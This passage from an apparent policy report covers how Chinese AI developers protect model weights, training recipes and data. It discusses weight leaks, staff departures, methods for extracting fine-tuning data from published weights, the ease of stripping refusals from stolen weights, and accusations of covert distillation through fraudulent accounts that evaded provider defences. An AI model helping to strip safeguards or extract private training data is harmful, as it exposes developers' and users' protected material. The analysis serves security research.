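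Alibaba announced its measures with Qwen4-Max on 16 November. The company said it had kept training data about finding and fixing software flaws but removed data meant to improve attack skills, Stan reports. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) presents the Alibaba and Tencent measures together as a way to make open-weight releases safer. That description fits Tencent's measures, but Qwen4-Max is closed. Alibaba may have been thinking of the smaller Qwen4 models it planned to publish, especially if it uses Qwen4-Max to train them, or it may just have wanted to limit misuse through its API.

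Such measures may leave a more dangerous version on the company's servers, depending on when the developer applies them. If the developer filters the data before training begins, the model never learns the removed material, and an unfiltered version need not exist. All three companies describe their cyber measures as filtering. If a developer instead trains a finished model to refuse certain requests or to lose an ability, an earlier checkpoint existed without that change. Alibaba's safety training on weapons was probably of this second kind, because developers normally add such training late. If so, an earlier version of Qwen4-Max answered questions about weapons more freely than the one customers use, and Alibaba may or may not have kept it.

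That version would matter less if Alibaba had published Qwen4-Max. Refusals are fairly easy to remove once someone has the weights, so a thief who stole the earlier checkpoint would save only a little work. It can be harder to restore an ability that the published model lacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some with material relevant to biological weapons filtered out. The filtered models remained poor at the subject even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The better a measure like this works on the published model, the more a thief would gain from a version without it.

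*Deep Ignorance* also shows one way an unfiltered twin can come about. O'Brien and colleagues needed models trained on unfiltered text to measure the filter's effect. A company might make the same comparison with small models, though training a second Hy4 for this purpose would hardly be worth the money. Safety tests can also produce dangerous checkpoints. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. This is a sensible way to find out what an attacker could do with a release, but the resulting weights are more dangerous than the published ones and need protection for longer.

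Filtering also leaves the developer holding the material it removed. A thief who copied Moonshot's removed practice tasks could use them to train the published Kimi model, without stealing any unreleased weights. It is unclear how well this would work. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot did not filter out, so the missing skill may be easier to restore than the missing biology knowledge was in O'Brien's experiment. Filtering the final Hy4 also does not affect the preview that Tencent had published in August. If Tencent trained the preview without the filter, the version with more attack skills is already free to download.

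News reports on the launches focus on what the companies took out of training. It is unclear whether Alibaba or Tencent keeps less restricted versions, and how either would guard them.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Two well-known leaks in Europe and the United States involved people the developers had trusted with the files. Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Researchers at universities, companies, governments and civil-society groups had to apply for the weights, and the licence ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link on the message board 4chan, which let downloaders share the files with one another. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but by then there was no central copy to remove.

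Within about a week of the leak, Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. In June 2023, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA in this way. In July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses. Meta said then that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. It did not approve them all, and many came after the leak, but a process meant to serve that many applicants could not have kept the weights secret for long.

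Mistral, a French developer, had shared its model with far fewer people. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, and other users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's hosted models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy. Mensch did not demand its removal and suggested, apparently in good humour, that the uploader credit Mistral. Enthusiasts made their own versions. Mistral launched a stronger closed model, Mistral Large, in February.

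Neither leak seems to have done its developer much commercial damage. Meta was not selling LLaMA, and Mistral already had a better model to sell. A leak of Qwen4-Max would cost Alibaba more, because the model is its current flagship and a paid product. Neither leaker had to break into the developer's systems, so strong defences against hackers would not have stopped them. A developer that gives weights to customers or software partners before release has to trust each of those organisations and every employee who can copy the file.

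Cheung and Wang, citing Reuters, write that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and that officials there raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Such a penalty might deter an employee or partner who wants to share a file with enthusiasts, but it would do less to stop a foreign intelligence service. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the files publicly, whereas a spy or rival company would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret.

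## Training recipes and the people who know them

Someone who steals a model's weights gets one model, which its developer will probably replace within a year. The training recipe, the knowledge needed to turn data and machines into a model, can improve every later model. Some of it is written down in code and documents, but engineers carry the rest in their heads and can take it to a competitor without copying a file.

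### The parts of a recipe

Publishing weights reveals the architecture, which the configuration files describe. V4-Pro, for example, has 61 layers, each with 384 blocks of weights called "experts", and uses six experts per layer for each token.

The weights reveal much less about how DeepSeek trained the model, because they hold only the end result. V4-Pro learned from 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, which took at least roughly 350,000 steps, and nobody can reconstruct those steps from the final weights. Researchers can sometimes recover traces of the training data from published weights, as the next section explains, but outsiders learn most of the recipe only if the developer describes it.

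The *data mixture* is the choice of texts, their proportions and their order in training. The *settings* include the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. *Infrastructure code* spreads training over thousands of chips and restarts it when a chip fails.

*Reinforcement-learning environments*, the practice tasks that Moonshot filtered for Kimi K3.1 Pro, need an automatic way to mark the results. *Maco-RL* (2026), which further trained the open Qwen3.8-27B on 20,875 tasks in four environments, gives an idea of the work they take. One environment contained 4,773 public tasks in which the model has to fix a reported fault in a program. Another started with 13,852 tasks and was cut to 6,412 by dropping those with a success rate above seven in eight, presumably because a model learns little from tasks it nearly always gets right.

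The remaining parts are failed experiments and practical know-how. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has examples of both. To reduce risk, DeepSeek kept many components that had passed only preliminary tests, and it admits that the resulting design is rather complicated. A rival can copy that design from the download but can't tell which parts it could safely leave out.

V4's error rate also jumped suddenly during training, and kept doing so even after DeepSeek returned to an earlier checkpoint. DeepSeek traced the problem to extreme values in the expert layers and found two remedies. One was to pick the experts for each batch using a slightly older copy of the weights, and the other was to cap certain values at 10. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why they work. A cap takes a line or two of code, but a team that had never heard of it could lose weeks of computing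 time before trying it.

### What DeepSeek and Alibaba write down

DeepSeek says that it publishes the weights, the code for running them and a technical report for every model, but it does not list training code. Alibaba's reports have become less regular. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* noted that the model came without a technical report and that Alibaba had not disclosed its training methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning published in November, still listed the report on Qwen3.5, a model released in February, as forthcoming. Yet *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) described a model whose weights Alibaba kept closed, so a developer can publish either the weights or the report without the other.

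The table therefore compares the V4 report with the older *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which Alibaba published in May 2025.

| Part of the recipe | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3 | What a rival could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Published in full | Published in full | Copy it |
| Data mixture | Total size and broad categories, but not sources or proportions | Total size, 119 languages and three stages, but not sources or most proportions | Build its own |
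| Settings | Learning rates, batch sizes and text lengths | How Alibaba chose learning rates and batch sizes, but not the values | Copy DeepSeek's and adjust them |
| Reinforcement learning | The method and the kinds of task, but not the tasks or marking guides | The method and the number of reasoning problems (3,995), but not the problems | Copy the method and make new tasks |
| Infrastructure code | Long descriptions, and public code for some components | Very little | Reuse the public parts and write the rest |
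| Failed experiments and know-how | Two remedies for unstable training, but few failures | Few failures | Rediscover most of it |

Both companies are readier to publish a method than the materials that go into it. For the last stage of V4's training, DeepSeek made more than ten specialist models, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then trained one general model to imitate them all, using the same kind of distillation as Alibaba did for its small Qwen3 models. DeepSeek adjusted the general model's weights to minimise

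w₁ × D₁ + w₂ × D₂ + w₃ × D₃ + …

Each D measures how far the general model's next-token probabilities are from those of one specialist, and each w is the importance DeepSeek gives that specialist. The report prints this formula without the values of w, and DeepSeek released the general model but not the specialists.

DeepSeek kept the specialist models' weights in one central storage system, and the training program loaded them as needed. These weights would be worth stealing even after V4's release, because a thief could use them to repeat the final stage of training without building the environments used to train the specialists.

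An early attempt to reproduce R1's training shows how much a good report can leave out. Researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the reinforcement-learning method DeepSeek had described to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model on which DeepSeek had also tried it. *DAPO* (2025) reports that their first version scored 30 on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, while DeepSeek's had scored 47. After changing several details, they reached 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. The largest single gain, from 42 to 50, came from skipping questions that the model always got right or always got wrong.

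Without the missing details, the team's score had been more than a third lower, but the team recovered them within about two months of R1's release. It then published its own code and data, so the next team did not have to repeat the work. However, this was a small experiment in one subject, with questions that have a single correct answer. Rebuilding DeepSeek's whole data set or its coding environments would take much longer.

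### Whether secrecy pays

The best argument for keeping a recipe secret is that developers reuse it. DeepSeek built V4's training data on V3's, adapted the later training stages from V3.2 and kept some settings close to those in its earlier research. Someone who copied the earlier data, methods and settings in 2025 would still have had useful material in 2026.

A better recipe can also substitute for a lot of computing power. Before the final stages of training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's own tests, although it has 284 billion parameters and V3.2 has 671 billion. Researchers commonly estimate training computation by multiplying the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens. By that estimate, V4-Flash took about a quarter less computation than V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed V3.2.

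How much a thief gains from a training recipe depends on how quickly it becomes outdated. Suppose a stolen recipe saves a rival $10 million on its next model, and the savings halve with each later generation. The rival saves $10 million, then $5 million, then $2.5 million and so on, for a total of about $20 million. If the savings fall by 90% each generation instead, the total is only about $11 million.

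Training methods seem to be near the fast end of that range, partly because Chinese developers keep publishing them. V4 uses Muon, a procedure for adjusting weights that a 2025 Moonshot paper showed how to use on large models. Moonshot in turn based Kimi K2's architecture on DeepSeek's V3. The cap that steadied V4's training had already appeared in OpenAI's open models. DeepSeek's method of merging specialists also builds on published work and resembles Alibaba's distillation of Qwen3. For one small model, Alibaba found that distillation took about a tenth as many chip-hours as reinforcement learning and gave better results.

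Outsiders also work on the published weights directly. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), apparently from a team outside DeepSeek, describes further training of the V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek can learn from such work without paying for it, though so can its rivals.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet Waves (暗涌) in July 2024 that keeping a technology closed gives a company only a temporary lead. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and the experience the team had built up. He thought the company lost little by publishing, and that publishing helped it attract researchers. Liang had an interest in appealing to recruits, but DeepSeek has kept publishing detailed reports since it became famous.

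Publishing its methods probably benefits a developer in DeepSeek's position, because rivals would soon find most of them anyway. The case for publishing data and environments is weaker, because they take a great deal of labour to build, stay useful for longer and do less for a researcher's reputation. DeepSeek and Alibaba roughly follow this division, publishing methods and withholding data and environments, although copyright worries may also be part of the reason.

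### Departures and hiring

If Liang is right that the team is the advantage, losing people can hurt a developer more than losing documents. An engineer couldn't memorise a model's weights but could remember its main settings, which fit in a paragraph, and what didn't work, which the company may never have written down. Changing jobs is normal and usually legal, so know-how probably leaves a company mainly through departing staff.

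Alibaba lost several people with this kind of knowledge in early 2026. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical leader, announced on X on 4 March that he was stepping down. Caixin Global's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) reported that Yu Bowen, who ran post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), resigned the same day, and that Hui Binyuan, a coding specialist, had left in January. Yu and Hui worked on the parts of the recipe that Qwen's reports describe least fully. Pan and Chen's *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026) reported that Alibaba told staff in a letter on 5 March that it would set up a task force to speed up model development.

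The reasons for Lin's exit are less certain. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said Alibaba had set Lin's team to compete with one under the AI researcher Steven Hoi. Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) describes disagreements over strategy and the laboratory's structure. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* reports, citing the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, that several younger researchers left on the same day as Lin. None of these reports shows that anyone took code or data.

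An investor quoted in KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* predicted that losing the group could delay Qwen by at least six months to a year. Alibaba released Qwen3.6 models within weeks, Qwen3.8-Max in August and Qwen4-Max in November. It might have moved faster with Lin, but its training recipe evidently did not depend on a few people, which also means that many of those who stayed could pass it on.

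Alibaba and its rivals both gain from such moves. Hui went to Meta, according to Caixin Global, and Alibaba hired Zhou Hao from Google DeepMind to take over Yu's work. In 2024 Zhou Chang, an earlier technical lead on Alibaba's large models, joined ByteDance. Luo Fuli, who contributed to DeepSeek's V3, later went to Xiaomi to lead its model team.

DeepSeek is unusually open about departures. The V4 report lists about 270 authors under research and engineering, with asterisks beside the ten who had left. Two of the ten, Daya Guo and Haowei Zhang, were core contributors to R1. Ten is a small share, but the list leaves out anyone who quit before working on V4.

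According to Caixin Global, Alibaba took Zhou Chang to arbitration over a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. Chinese law limits these agreements to two years and requires the former employer to pay compensation throughout. Two years is long enough for much of what an engineer knows to go out of date. A non-compete works less well if the new employer is Meta, because California, where Meta is based, treats most such agreements as void.

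Trade-secret law is easier to enforce against someone who copies files than against someone who remembers what was in them. In the best-known AI case, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software while he was working with Chinese start-ups. They said he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The case would have been much harder to bring if he had only remembered the useful parts.

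### Travel limits

Chinese authorities reportedly restrict foreign travel by leading AI staff, though the evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources. In March 2025 the authorities advised AI executives not to visit the United States, partly for fear of leaks and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May, citing people familiar with the matter, that some staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. In September, 黃's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (2026) summarised another Bloomberg report that the approval rule now covered the spouses and children of some of these people, even for short trips. The rule was not a complete ban, and it was unclear how many families it affected.

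China has also published similar but weaker restrictions. 黃 explains that State Council regulations in force since 15 September let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country who have broken rules on export controls or technology transfer and may have endangered China's industrial or technological security. A researcher who has broken no rule should not be affected, so the regulations do not confirm the reported approval system. Separate investment rules took effect on 1 July. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes that they restrict sending technical staff abroad. This restriction applies in connection with exports China prohibits.

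These measures protect China's developers as a group more than any one company. They might stop a Qwen engineer from joining Meta in California, but would not stop them from joining ByteDance in Beijing. They could also make it harder for the most tightly restricted companies to recruit, if researchers prefer employers whose staff can still travel.

### Protecting know-how and protecting weights

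Weights are easier to guard than a recipe because the file is so large. A developer can keep it on a small number of machines, limit who may copy it and restrict how much data those machines send out. With a limit of one gigabyte an hour, copying out V4-Pro's 865-gigabyte public file would take 36 days, which gives the developer time to notice. The same limit doesn't protect training settings, which take up only a few kilobytes.

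A developer can protect the written part of a recipe by restricting each code repository to the people who need it and logging who reads what. It can also divide the work so that the people who design coding tasks do not see the full data mixture. DeepSeek's specialist models suit this approach because separate teams could train them, but anyone merging the models would need access to all of them.

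Compartments slow research, since people find mistakes and borrow ideas by looking at one another's work. They can also conflict with how researchers want to organise a laboratory. Caixin Global reports that Lin wanted to bring pre-training (the long first stage on ordinary text) and post-training closer together, while other companies were separating them. Fewer people know the whole recipe when the teams are separate, although neither side of that dispute seems to have had security in mind.

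Training recipes can also leak through coding assistants, because an engineer who uses a rival's hosted model sends the rival pieces of the company's code. DeepSeek asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, and 52% said yes while another 39% leaned toward yes. A company with a good model of its own can ban outside assistants without slowing its engineers much.

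Restricting access to code also helps protect its integrity. In 2024 ByteDance sued a former intern for 8 million yuan, accusing him of sabotaging a training run by tampering with the code. Requiring a second person to approve every change would make such sabotage harder.

When an employee resigns, a developer can withdraw their access, check what they copied recently and decide whether a non-compete is worth paying for. It may have only days to do so. Lin resigned on 3 March, according to KrASIA, and Caixin Global gives 7 March as his last day. Checking for copied files does not protect what the person remembers, so the most useful protection for know-how may be to give people good reasons to stay.

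## Training data, and what published weights reveal about it

A developer can keep its training data on secure servers, but it can't remove every trace of that data from the weights it publishes. Anyone who downloads the weights can search them for text from the training data. How much they find, and how much it matters, depends on the kind of data.

### Why developers keep data secret

*Collected text*, mostly from web pages and books, makes up the bulk of a large model's training data. Rivals can get much of the same text. For example, DeepSeek-Math, one of DeepSeek's earlier models, used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Developers still have a competitive reason for secrecy, because rivals would like to know how they chose and filtered their text, but the risk of copyright lawsuits is probably a bigger reason. DeepSeek has said that it used e-books for V3, but according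 to Stanford CRFM it has not made clear whether it took them from an existing collection. Someone also asked on GitHub, a website for sharing code, for the name of DeepSeek's web crawler, which website owners need to block it, but nobody had answered when Stanford's researchers looked.

*Purchased or labelled data* is much smaller and costs far more per item. DeepSeek licenses some text from other companies, and its researchers write or annotate question-and-answer pairs for the later stages of training. To start R1's training, DeepSeek assembled a few thousand long worked solutions, some of which human annotators had cleaned up. The main reason to hide data like this is that a rival could use a copy immediately. Contracts may also stop a developer from naming its suppliers. Questions about annotators might also embarrass a company, and DeepSeek has not disclosed what its annotators earn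 or where they work.

*Model-generated data* consists of answers, worked solutions or practice tasks that a model has written. A developer hides this data for competitive reasons, and also to avoid legal trouble and embarrassment if it used a rival's model against the rival's terms. Such data seems valuable enough that a shortage can delay a launch. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. An unnamed source blamed the delay partly on US companies' better safeguards against distillation.

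*User records* are the chats and files that users send to the hosted service. Developers must keep them secret mainly to protect users' privacy, and privacy law penalizes failures. DeepSeek says that a small portion of its question-and-answer pairs may come from what users typed, that it first removes anything that could identify them, and that users can opt out. The full chats stay on the company's servers. In January 2025, DeepSeek left a database containing some of these chats open to the internet, which a later section covers.

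### How training leaves traces

Each piece of training text changes a model's weights slightly, but a sentence that appears only once among trillions of words usually leaves no detectable trace. If a passage appears hundreds of times, or belongs to a small data set used late in training, the model may learn to reproduce it almost word for word, which researchers call *memorisation*.

The weights cannot hold most of the collected text because there is far too much of it. At roughly four bytes per token, V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens would fill about 130 terabytes, about 150 times the size of the 865-gigabyte public file. But *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fine-tuning set may take up less than a gigabyte, while a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes at ordinary precision. Such a model has ample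 room to memorise a set of that size. DeepSeek tells its users that a model "does not store copies of the original training data". This is right for nearly all of the data by volume, but too strong as a general rule.

Publishing the weights makes these traces much easier to look for. A company that offers only hosted access can charge for every query, notice unusual use, block suspicious answers and close accounts. It also controls how the user's text reaches the model. Someone with the weights can query the model millions of times on their own machines without the developer knowing. They can also see the model's exact probabilities, compare two versions of it weight by weight, and keep searching the weights for years as methods improve.

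### Finding substitutes for the original data

Morris and colleagues asked whether an outsider could use published weights to find data as useful as the data the developer had kept private. They assumed the outsider has two versions of a model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. DeepSeek published such a pair, V3's base model and R1. The difference between the two versions shows which direction the private data moved the weights, and their method searches a large public collection for texts that would together have moved the weights in a similar direction.

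For the main experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 with 355 million parameters, to sort texts into categories, using 10,000 training examples per task. The method then chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which were in the real training data. The team trained a fresh copy of the original model on the chosen passages, with labels supplied by the fine-tuned model, and measured how often this copy put new texts in the right category.

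| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen using the weights | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 categories | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Factual articles, 14 categories | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews, 2 categories | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The chosen passages closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between random and real data on the news task, but only about a third on film reviews, possibly because Wikipedia contains plenty of text that resembles news but little that resembles film reviews.

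The team also fine-tuned two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on ordinary web text. For the larger model, random passages gave a perplexity of 3.3 (lower is better), passages chosen using the weights gave 2.3, and the real data gave 2.0. On the smaller model, the method reached 2.61, only slightly better than the 2.63 from simply picking the most predictable passages.

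None of this recovered the developer's actual data. In the Llama tests, the chosen passages were hardly more similar to the real training set than random ones, even though they worked much better as training material. But the selection came closer to the real training set as the researchers mixed more of the real data into the public collection. Weights may therefore help someone confirm that a developer used a particular public data set, but they are less likely to help with data that has never been public and doesn't resemble any public data.

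A developer can block this method by publishing only the finished version of a model, but that makes the release less useful to researchers, who often prefer to start from the base model.

### Getting a model to repeat its data

A model can also generate text that closely matches its own fine-tuning data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues, most of them then at Google DeepMind, studied how often this happens. They use *alignment data* to mean data that makes a model safer and any data a developer selects to improve particular skills, such as mathematics or following instructions. They needed models whose developers had published this data so that they could check the results.

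The researchers began with the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its fine-tuning set has 939,000 examples. Their method uses formatting that first appears in the later stages of training and that only someone running the weights fully controls. They generated a million texts with the model and searched the fine-tuning set for the closest match to each one.

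A search of the model's output for word-for-word copies of its training data found almost nothing. Comparing the texts by meaning, using a second model that turns each text into a list of numbers, produced at least ten times as many matches. In one case, the model wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same sum and correct answer as a real example but different wrong answers. A rival could train on that question just as well as on the original, though a copyright lawyer might not call it a copy.

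To test how useful the recovered text was, the team fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 generated examples and compared it with one trained on the real set. The two models scored within five percentage points of each other on seven of eight standard tests, and the model trained on generated text did better on three of those seven. On the eighth test, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, the model trained on generated text scored 50% and the other scored 66%. The researchers had used Google's Gemini 2.5 to filter and process the generated text, which may account for some of the first model's performance.

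The most relevant result for DeepSeek and Alibaba concerns reinforcement learning, because both companies publish their methods for it but withhold the tasks. Barbero and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on public mathematics problems. They found some of the training problems word for word in 100,000 texts that the model generated. This surprised them, since reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, not for reproducing the question. They then trained Qwen2.5 on 57,000 problems, extracted 57,000 problems from the trained model and used those to train a fresh copy of Qwen2.5. The two models did about equally well on four mathematics tests.

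These were mathematics problems with short answers, though. A coding environment also includes the program to be fixed and the tests that grade the model's work. The tests are among the most laborious parts to build, and a model does not normally read them during training, so its weights probably contain little about them.

The model reproduced some training examples closely and others hardly at all. It did best on those that resembled material from earlier in training or appeared in several versions. The team also tried a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba, which produced a programmer's question about a Python error and a worked solution to a problem about nested square roots. Both looked like training examples, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were because Alibaba has not published the data.

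The best evidence on collected text concerns books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of a few famous books, including the first Harry Potter novel, although the models tested had not memorised most of the books. This kind of test requires a copy of the book to compare against. It can therefore support a lawsuit over a book that the author already suspects a developer of using, but it cannot identify everything else the developer trained on.

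### The distillation accusations

A Chinese developer that trained its models on answers from an American developer's models would very much like to hide that fact, but its published weights might contain evidence of it. The accusations of 2026 show how much such evidence can prove.

OpenAI made one of the first such accusations that year. In a memo of 12 February to a committee of the US House of Representatives, it accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had detected new methods for getting around its defences. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell access to in China. MiniMax accounted for over 13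 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, the company said in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks through almost 25,000 accounts.

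These numbers are small compared with the amount of text used in the first stage of training. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would equal 0.16% of the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training data. But they would make a large fine-tuning set, with about 30 times as many examples as OLMo 2's. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could matter if it chose the questions well.

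The US government then joined in. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones and that the United States could impose sanctions, MeriTalk reported. He named no companies and gave no technical evidence, according to *Bessent warns Chinese AI firms could face US sanctions over IP theft*. The next day, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. Their advisory listed the models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according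 to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

### How the Chinese side replied

Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's letter. DeepSeek's most specific statement predates the 2026 accusations. The company said it had not intentionally added text from OpenAI's models in the final part of V3's first training stage. This fairly narrow denial does not mention Claude or cover fine-tuning, where a rival's answers would be most useful.

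China's Ministry of Commerce went further in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on 27 July. It said the American claims lacked "any actual evidence" and pointed to how soon Chinese models had appeared after American ones. That timing is weak evidence against distillation, because Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

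The ministry also called the accusations a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Some have, including the US company Thinking Machines, which used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early fine-tuning data for its own model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But Moonshot gives Kimi K2.5 away, whereas Anthropic says the Chinese developers broke its terms and used fraudulent accounts. After the September advisory, the ministry repeated that distillation was a neutral technique used around the world and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

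Both governments accept some distillation. Kratsios defended its use for making smaller, more efficient models and objected only to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The word "theft" makes the law on unauthorised distillation sound more settled than it is. In June, Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) noted that US export controls did not cover the practice.

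### What the evidence can prove

Bessent may have meant "watermark" literally or loosely. A literal watermark is a slight skew in a model's choice of words, in a pattern that only the company behind the model can detect. Another model trained on enough of the watermarked text picks up some of the skew. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues could detect this with high confidence even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. The test works better with the weights than through a hosted service, so publishing the weights makes the skew easier to detect. In the loose sense, a watermark could be any telltale sign, such as a Chinese model introducing itself as Claude.

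| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls itself Claude or shares Claude's habits | Some of its training text probably came from Claude | Whether the developer collected that text or picked it up from web pages |
| A statistical watermark | The model learned from a fair amount of marked text | Who obtained the text, and whether they broke any terms |
| A provider's account records | People linked to the developer collected answers | Whether the answers went into a particular model, and how much they helped |
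| The developer's own papers, patents and job adverts | Its researchers used or planned to use such data | Whether the released model depends on it |

Anthropic's case rests on account records. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. These records are stronger evidence of who queried its models than anything in the weights could be. However, Anthropic described the records without publishing them, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

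Some uses of Claude would leave little trace in the weights. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns from Claude's scores without being trained on Claude's text.

Kratsios made his accusation on 22 July, five days before Moonshot published K3's weights. Unless the government had obtained the weights early, its information must have come from K3's answers, account records or intelligence. Also on 22 July, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Bloomberg that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT, according to Axios. Now that K3's weights are public, OpenAI can examine them for evidence without a time limit.

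Developers' own documents may reveal more than their models do. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job adverts and other records and, without needing to analyse any weights, found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

### How much a release gives away

Publishing weights exposes very little of a developer's data by volume, and nobody has shown how to recover a list of sources, a supplier's contract or the instructions given to annotators. Fine-tuning data is much more exposed. Barbero's experiments suggest that an outsider might recover a large part of its value, though not necessarily the original examples. But those experiments used models with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and V4-Pro has more than 100 times as many. A larger model can memorise more, but its developer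 probably also used a larger and more varied fine-tuning set, so it is hard to guess whether recovery would be easier or harder.

Even if rivals recovered much of V4-Pro's training data, the competitive harm to DeepSeek would be limited, because its MIT licence already lets them train on the model's answers as much as they like. Barbero and colleagues note that training on a model's answers is partly training on its original data, because some of that data comes back in the answers. DeepSeek accepted most of this loss when it chose the licence. Alibaba has more to lose if its smaller open models share fine-tuning data with the closed Qwen4-Max, since searching the open models might then reveal some of the data used to train the closed one.

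Leaks matter more when a developer keeps data secret for legal or privacy reasons than when it is protecting the data from rivals. Recovered data is useful to a rival only if it includes thousands of good examples, but a single book can give an author grounds for a legal claim, and the release of a single medical question can harm a user. DeepSeek says it removes identifying details, and no public evidence shows that anyone has recovered a DeepSeek user's chat from its weights. Before release, a developer must remove duplicates and personal details from the training data and test whether an outsider could extract sensitive text from the model.

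A thief would still gain more by stealing the original data than by searching the weights, because the theft would yield a complete, error-free copy, along with the marking tests and the record of where each item came from.

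## Where the computing power comes from and who controls the machines

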